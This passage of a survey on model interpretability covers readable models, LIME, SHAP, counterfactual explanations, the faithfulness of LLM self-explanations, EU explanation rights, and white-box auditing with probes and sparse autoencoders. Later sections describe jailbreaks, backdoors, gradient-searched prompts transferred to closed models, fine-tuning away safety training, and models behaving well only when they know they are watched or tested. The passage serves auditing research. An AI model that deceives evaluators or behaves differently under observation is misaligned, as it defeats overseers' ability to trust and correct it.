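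Reading a model helps less when the model is large. Caruana and colleagues also built a readmission model from the records of 195,901 patients, and it had 4,456 terms. That was too many to examine in the paper, so they showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. This sorting helps a doctor with one patient, but a harmful pattern could still be among the thousands of terms that nobody has checked.

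### What outsiders learned about COMPAS

American courts and prisons use COMPAS scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The owner, Northpointe (now equivant), kept the formula secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The news organisation ProPublica published it with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that the software was biased against black people. The evidence included different error rates for black and white defendants and a regression in which race helped predict the score after allowing for age and criminal history.

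Northpointe rejected the findings, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criticised the statistics. On the same records, the short CORELS list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, so Rudin saw no reason for courts to rely on a secret score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of Northpointe's formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the violence score as a sum of five terms, including age multiplied by a negative weight, which implies that the score falls in a straight line with age if the other terms stay the same. They reasoned that a defendant with no criminal record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for his age if he also gave the least risky answers to the other questions. If the data included someone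 like this in every age group, the lowest score at each age would show the effect of age alone.

Those lowest scores formed a bent line when plotted against age. On the general reoffending score, each additional ten years lowered the raw score by about 0.56 points for people under 33, but by only 0.21 for people over 50. ProPublica's regression had assumed a straight line. Because Black defendants in the data were younger on average, a badly fitted age term could have made race look more important than it was. When the team subtracted its age curve and predicted the remainder with boosted trees, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

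That conclusion is much less certain than the bend in the age curve. The team had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, which it expected to correlate strongly with race. Its method also assumed that the inputs' effects add together, and only Northpointe could check that.

Northpointe replied that the guide gave an informal description and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that they were right about age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the team had counted charges. When the team switched to arrests, a clearer relationship between the score and criminal history began to appear, which weakened their earlier suggestion that the score hardly used criminal history.

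The number of inputs was also in dispute. Rudin had argued that a form with more than 130 entries is prone to typing errors, and that with a 1% error rate per entry, more than half of all forms would contain one. For 130 entries, the figure is 73%. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26 items. At the same error rate, about 23% of defendants would have an error in at least one of those 26.

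Secrecy made such mistakes hard to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole, found an error on his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had changed his score. Northpointe said the agencies using COMPAS had full access to its logic, but Rodríguez did not. His case supports publishing the formula more directly than it supports choosing simpler models. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if Northpointe published its formula.

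### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that many fields have accurate models people can read. Breiman called having many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. The Rashomon set for a data set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

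Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well, according to theoretical work cited in *VAR* (2025). When chance decides much of the outcome, a complicated model has little extra pattern to find. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, reported something similar in his reply to Breiman, quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). His models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally well on test cases. The argument is weaker for tasks with little noise, such as letter recognition, where Breiman's forest made far fewer errors than a single tree.

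A large Rashomon set is also a problem for readable models. Two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients can disagree about up to 200 of them, so a patient's treatment may depend on which model the hospital happened to choose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation of an opaque model describes one arbitrary member of the set. The same is true of a readable model, as Breiman argued about regressions. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), little research has examined how to choose which additive model to show users.

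### How much accuracy readability costs

For tabular data, recent comparisons mostly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 data sets. Explainable boosting machines had the highest mean AUROC, 0.9188, ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two widely used programs for building boosted trees. The lead came from the 16 artificial data sets. Judging by the averages, the three methods were within about 0.001 of one another on the 24 real ones.

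*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that screen for cardiovascular disease. An explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

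The results are less favourable for smaller or more traditional readable models. The compact models introduced in the 40-data-set comparison trailed the leading methods by 0.006 to 0.014. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat standard interpretable models on nearly every data set tested but fell slightly below XGBoost on three. Compact models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which ran sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets, found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work because a flawed model in a hospital or court can do more harm. But a judge could memorise the three-rule list and not the dozens of curves in a boosting machine, so evidence that boosting machines match opaque models doesn't show that a model simple enough to memorise would.

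For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training examples. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. She reports that these networks are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced a way to find many good prototype networks for one task, so that people can choose among them. The comparisons are part of the network's real calculation, but an ordinary neural network still produces the features being compared, so a person can read only the last step.

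Readable models are harder still to build for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes restricting a language model during training so that its internal parts are easier to interpret. That may help people understand some of the model's behaviour, but it would still be much less readable than a scoring system that a person can work through by hand. Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer was mainly about structured data, so it gives little reason to expect a language model that a person could follow from input to output.

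### Whether readers catch mistakes

Even if a readable model is just as accurate, people may not use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its weights and others saw a closed box, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

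People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they were no more likely to follow their model's advice than people with the eight-input closed box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced the apartment. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the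 weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

Rudin's side can reply that these participants were laypeople who saw each apartment briefly, while the doctors in the pneumonia project knew the disease and questioned the rule before anyone used a model on patients. The experiments also kept the predictions fixed, so they could not measure the improvement from reading a model, correcting the data and fitting it again.

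The reply works less well for another benefit that Rudin claims. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and she argues that a judge who could read the formula would see this and adjust the risk. That judge would be in much the same position as the participants, who also saw a prediction from a model that had left out a relevant fact. A court that adopted a readable score would still need to test whether judges who saw its weights corrected more of its mistakes.

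## The case for explaining a closed model from its answers

An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what counted against her, even if the lender never replaces its model with a readable one. Supporters of query-based explanation think that the lender, or an outsider with permission to query the model, can often find out by running the model on altered copies of her application and seeing how the answers change. The same program can do this for a logistic regression or a neural network, and the lender can keep the model's weights private.

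Such explanations can expose faults that a good test result hides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. But the explanations of its answers listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The test messages came from the same collection, so these words helped the classifier there too. Readers of the explanations could see that it would probably fail on messages from elsewhere.

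### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a surrogate model around a single case. The program makes altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a message, and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the answers, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If f is the model, g the surrogate and π(z) the weight on an altered copy z, the program looks for the g that minimises

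sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

while using no more than a set number of inputs. The surrogate could also be a small decision tree, or a description that a language model writes. Rudin's objection that a simpler surrogate must be wrong somewhere still holds, but this one only has to be right near the case it explains.

Take the readmission patient who has a prior admission and lives alone. An auditor can query all four kinds of patient. Suppose every changed input halves a copy's weight, so that the patient herself counts 1, the two patients who differ from her in one input count ½ each, and the patient who differs in both counts ¼. The best-fitting surrogate is then

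log-odds ≈ −2.4 + 1.4A + 1.2B

It gives this patient a log-odds of 0.2, close to the model's 0.3. The weights on A and B depend on how wide a neighbourhood the auditor chooses. The weights would be 1.25 and 1.05 if all four patients counted equally, and would approach 1.7 and 1.5 if the distant patients counted for almost nothing.

Ribeiro and colleagues fitted their surrogates to probabilities rather than log-odds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that log-odds suit a linear formula better, but that the weights then relate less directly to the output people see.

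LIME usually draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. More queries reduce it and need not take long. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Other problems remain however many queries the auditor makes. The model may be so nonlinear near the case that no linear formula fits, although the program can report the poor fit. The auditor may also alter the wrong things. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", blanking out patches will not show that the colour made the difference.

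### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used it to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input. They also proved that only Shapley's numbers meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and an input that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its number must not fall.

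The values come from revealing a patient's details one at a time and noting how the average output changes at each step. In the readmission example, suppose half of all patients have a prior admission, half live alone, and the two are independent. For the patient with both, the average outputs are as follows.

| What is known about the patient | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.075 |
| Prior admission | −0.45 |
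| Lives alone | −0.55 |
| Both | 0.3 |

If we learn about the prior admission first, the average rises by 0.625, from −1.075 to −0.45. If we learn about it second, the average rises by 0.85, from −0.55 to 0.3. The Shapley value of the prior admission is the mean of these two rises, 0.7375. For living alone, the rises are 0.525 and 0.75, and their mean is 0.6375. The two Shapley values sum to 1.375, the difference between this patient's log-odds and the average.

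With more inputs, the program has to average over every order in which it could receive them. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia model form about 70 trillion possible sets, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

The two numbers for the readmission patient hide the interaction between her risk factors. Consider a different model:

log-odds = −2.45 + 1.475A + 1.275B

The second model has no interaction term, yet it has the same average and gives this patient the same log-odds and the same two Shapley values. For someone with neither risk factor, however, it predicts 7.9%, while the original model predicts 11.9%. Nobody could tell from this patient's explanation which of the two models the hospital was using. Some versions of the method also give a number to each pair of inputs, which would reveal the interaction but make the explanation longer.

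### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the aims of the person affected, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have received the loan if it had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score p because certain inputs had the values v, and would have returned p′ if they had been v′ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally v′ differs from v as little as possible.

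A program can find a counterfactual by trying altered inputs and keeping the one closest to the original that changes the decision. Somebody has to define "closest", because there is no natural way to compare £1,000 of income with a year in the same job. The applicant may also be unable to make the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues therefore think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than one.

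Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 50%. The patient with both risk factors, at 57.4%, has two simple counterfactuals. Her predicted risk would be 19.8% without the prior admission, or 23.1% if she lived with somebody. She can't undo the admission, but a relative might be able to stay with her.

Both statements report what the model itself returns, so Rudin's argument against surrogates does not apply to them. An applicant can test a counterfactual by reapplying with a higher income, as long as the lender has not changed its model.

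### Causes and other cases

If the relative moves in, the patient's score will fall to 23.1%, but her real risk may fall less or stay the same. People who live alone may differ from other patients in ways that a relative's company does not change. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual describes what the model's output depends on and requires no knowledge of causes. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model would likewise list asthma among the things that lowered a patient's predicted risk.

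An explanation of one prediction also reveals little about the others. Living alone, for example, counts for much less in a patient without a prior admission, because the two factors interact. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest explaining a varied set of individual cases to get an overall picture. This covers more of the model, but it will miss a fault that affects only kinds of cases not included in the set.

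### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on models for tables, text and images. LIME and a version of SHAP needed only to query the model, while the other four used its gradients. On a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. But on photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

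In a separate survey, 14 people said they ran into such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. When participants had to choose between two explanations, they often preferred the one that fitted their intuition. That habit can lead people to reject a useful explanation, such as the one that exposed "Posting", which was valuable because it looked wrong.

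Defenders reply that methods can give different numbers because they measure different things. For the readmission patient with both risk factors, three calculations on the log-odds scale give these results.

| Calculation | Prior admission | Living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (share of the difference from the average patient) | 0.7375 | 0.6375 |
| LIME weight (slope of the surrogate fitted around her) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
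| Fall in her log-odds if only this input changes | 1.7 | 1.5 |

All six numbers are correct. Even the order of the Shapley values can change with the comparison group. On a ward where 90% of patients have a prior admission, her Shapley values would be about 0.15 for the prior admission and 0.73 for living alone, because a prior admission hardly sets her apart there. The LIME weights would not change. A hospital that reports Shapley values therefore has to say which patients it compared her with.

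SHAP has two main versions, which differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose the records also have a column for whether anybody else lives at the patient's address. The model ignores this column, which is always the opposite of living alone. The conditional version averages over patients who match what is already known, so learning this column has the same effect as learning that the patient lives alone. It gives 0.775 to the prior admission, 0.3 to living alone and 0.3 to the ignored column. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, and it gives the ignored column zero. To do so, it has to query the model about impossible patients, who are recorded as both living alone and sharing their address. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but offered the independence assumption as a shortcut for calculating it.

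*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data", and considers both useful. Checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden input requires the interventional version, because the conditional one can give credit to an input the model never uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to always name the version they calculated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) supplies confidence intervals for the conditional version but calls the choice between the two "not a settled matter".

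Another response is to change the model during training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the training goals. This would spare users a difficult choice, but two methods can agree and still both mislead. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues has also shown that model owners can make explanations misleading on purpose.

### What attributions can't reveal

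An attribution, such as the Shapley values above, gives one number for each input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask the more basic question of whether someone who sees only these numbers can tell how the output would respond if an input changed slightly. The loan applicant, for instance, wants to know whether a higher income would help.

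Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. The numbers add up to the difference between the output and its average, and when the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's number depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both. The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous and that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks. Any rule for answering yes or no from the attribution alone then satisfies

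lowest chance of a correct yes + lowest chance of a correct no ≤ 1

where each chance is the lowest over all the models for which that answer is right. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The Shapley value of an applicant's income may not show whether a pay rise would raise her score. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, so this value is her score minus the average score. She earns £30,000, and the score rises with income around that level. If the lender changes the model only for people who earn more than £100,000, until the average score equals hers, the Shapley value of her income becomes zero, although a pay rise would still raise her score. With other changes at high incomes, the lender could give her income any Shapley value without changing how the model scores people who earn about as much as she does.

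Real models might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

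These results do not cover the readmission model, whose inputs take only two values, or linear models, for which attributions give the right answer. As an alternative to attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply changing the input and querying the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would usually be enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. Their objection is therefore much stronger against SHAP than against counterfactual explanations, which already rely on such queries.

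*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a further problem with correlated inputs. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model in a Rashomon set may rely more on the first and another on the second. No single ranking can then be right about both models, so a ranking meant to cover both has to leave the two inputs tied. This matters more to a researcher who wants to know which inputs are important in general than to the loan applicant, who is contesting one model's decision.

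### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences, at almost no cost. Nothing guarantees that the sentences describe how it reached the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they at least help an observer predict what the model will do. They gave 18 models short descriptions, mostly of people, and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models acted as observers. They predicted the first model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two details, once with its explanation and once without. The score is

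(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they provide a quarter of the possible improvement. On this measure, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which included human observers, also had positive results.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

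*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for more varied behaviour, much of it from real users' conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it. The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits like this one. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

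The results may differ largely because the tests do. Mayne and colleagues' questions had a few named inputs, so a model's explanation could include a rule that an observer could apply to the next case. In an ordinary conversation, the cause might be a parameter name or a phrase that never appears in the explanation. Even in the simpler tests, scores averaged 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas.

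The two teams also differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a model's own explanation was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more useful than an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and then trained each on the same information about the other model. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other did. The two comparisons measure different abilities, but any advantage from self-knowledge looks small.

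Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that their reasoning is more faithful than that of earlier models, but not entirely faithful. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it with a different argument each time.

An auditor can treat a model's explanation of its own answer as a guess and test it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models write an edit that should change their answer, then checks whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated a broader search that only requires querying the model. For each odd behaviour, an AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. This works for causes that an auditor can add to or remove from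 a prompt. It is much harder to test whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised that it was being tested.

### What European law requires

In February 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice held that a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The phone company had refused her the contract, worth €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court's view differed from that of Wachter and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

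Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, because she could not easily understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A surrogate that reached similar scores from other inputs would be harder to defend, since it would not describe the principles actually applied to her. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

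The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, such as when a loan officer relies on a score. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not prescribe a method of explanation, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

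Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, so people may have difficulty using it before then.

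## The case for examining weights and activations

An auditor who studies a model only by querying it learns only about the cases she thought to try. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal that a model fails, but however many she makes, she can't rule out further failures without assuming something about the inputs she didn't try. Ordinary test questions are especially likely to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a specific trigger.

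Queries also can't show which part of a product produced a response. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a filter may have deleted its answer before the user saw it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

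Google took the opposite view in 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for weights, because the code that runs a neural network contains almost nothing of what the network has learned.

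### Searching with gradients

Gradients give an auditor a faster way to look for failures when a model has many inputs. A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a single calculation backwards through the network shows how a small change in each would affect the output. An auditor who could only query the model would need at least one query per value to learn the same thing. For the readmission patient with both risk factors, the gradient of the log-odds saves little work, because the auditor can get its two values, 1.7 and 1.5, by changing one input at a time.

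To search for a failure in an image model, the auditor uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the failure more likely, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so programs use the gradient to pick out promising word replacements and then try them. The prompts they find often look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

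Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this kind of search, although the attackers could not see either model's weights. They developed the prompts using a model with published weights, then tried them on the closed models. Auditors with only black-box access can do the same, but the method depends on the two models sharing a weakness. Casper and colleagues see many black-box attacks as roundabout versions of white-box ones.

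With white-box access, an auditor can also alter the activations directly. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, because the inner layers represent concepts and not just words or pixels. In image models, several studies have found that networks resistant to these attacks also tend to resist attacks through the input. A failure found by altering activations is weaker evidence than one caused by an input, since there may be no input that would produce the altered activations.

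Retraining a model can reveal abilities that it has but does not normally show. Developers train language models not to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge often stays in the weights. Researchers have almost entirely undone this safety training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same and then questions the model can estimate what a thief, or a customer allowed to retrain it, could get out of it.

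### What a probe can find

Attacks are used to find failures, but Casper and colleagues hope that internal access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy. Even 500 balanced replies would show only that the model did not pander in those conversations. Activations that did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence, because the model would then have no basis for pandering on any question.

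The usual probe is a logistic regression on the activations. If h is the list of activations at one point in the network, the probe's estimate that the user is conservative is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The auditor records h for conversations in which she knows the user's politics, fits w and b to some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. If half the users are conservative and the probe is right about half the time, it has found nothing.

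The auditor is unlikely to get that result at every layer. The first layer of a language model represents little more than the words themselves, so if a user writes "as a conservative", a probe can read the user's politics from that word in any model, sycophantic or not. She has to look at later layers, where the model computes its reply. Even there, a linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. She will usually find that the information is present, and then she needs to know whether the model uses it.

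A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes how models recall facts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it immediately retrieves many facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the rest of the sentence shows which one it will need. If the sentence turns out to be about his sport, a probe could find "Chicago" in the activations even though the city plays no part in the answer.

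To test whether a model uses some information, researchers intervene. They run the model as far as one layer, change the activations there, and let it finish. For example, they can replace h with

h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

which removes everything that the probe was reading. If the replies to political questions change, the model was probably using that information. If they stay the same, the model may have ignored it, or may hold a second copy that this probe does not read. Researchers can also add or subtract a fixed multiple of w to strengthen or weaken a concept, which they call steering.

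### Why weights are hard to read

Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Mechanistic interpretability has a larger aim, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as reverse engineering what neural networks have learned into algorithms and concepts people can understand. Casper and colleagues think that someone with this understanding could predict how a model would act on whole classes of input, and so find evidence against failures nobody has seen. They add that researchers have done such thorough analyses only for simple tasks, and that extending them to large models remains unsolved.

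Part of the difficulty is that different weights can compute the same thing. Someone could build the readmission model as a small neural network with one hidden unit, which outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8A + 0.6B + 0.9 × max(0, A + B − 1)

Someone else could build it with a different hidden unit:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8A + 1.5B − 0.9 × max(0, B − A)

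The unit in the first network is active only for patients with both risk factors, while the unit in the second is active only for patients who live alone and have no prior admission. Both networks give the same four predictions as the original formula, so no one could distinguish them by querying them. Two people who each examined a different network would explain the model differently, and both would be right about the weights they read.

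The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. A researcher who knows what the seventh unit does in one network therefore can't infer what the seventh unit does in a separately trained network.

A single unit may not have a clear meaning. In image models, researchers found units that responded to cars and traced them back to units that responded to wheels. Dario Amodei (2025) reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company, Anthropic, looked for similar units in language models. A few had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units.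 For example, two units can represent three concepts.

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same value for the second concept as for the third, so nobody could work out what it means by studying it alone. The two units together identify the concept, but only if few concepts are present at once. If all three were present, their patterns would add up to zero in both units, just as if none were present.

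### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the mixed concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds h from that list as closely as it can. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

where ĥ is the rebuilt list and none of the numbers in f is negative. The first term measures the rebuilding error. The second term keeps most of the numbers at zero, and λ sets how much that counts. With the two units above, a successful autoencoder would give each of the three concepts its own number in f. Researchers call these numbers features, and work out what a feature means from the texts that make it large. They often have another AI model do this naming.

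Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature clearly affected its output. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total, and an auditor who finds no feature for deception among them can't conclude that the model has none.

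Researchers use circuit tracing to find the connections between features. They give the model a prompt, measure how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later ones, and keep the strongest links. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin". Researchers can test this explanation by replacing the "Texas" feature with "California", which should change the answer to Sacramento if the model relies on that feature. By 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

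Amodei nevertheless considered the field close to a breakthrough. He wanted a kind of "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, because Amodei feared that very powerful AI might arrive before the scan was ready. He wanted to look inside models mainly because behaviour is poor evidence about deception. A deceptive model would try to behave well when people are watching, so asking it about its intentions is a bit like asking someone if he is a terrorist.

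### Disappointing results

A month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at a practical task, detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests inside jailbreaks and prompts that only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful that had not appeared in training.

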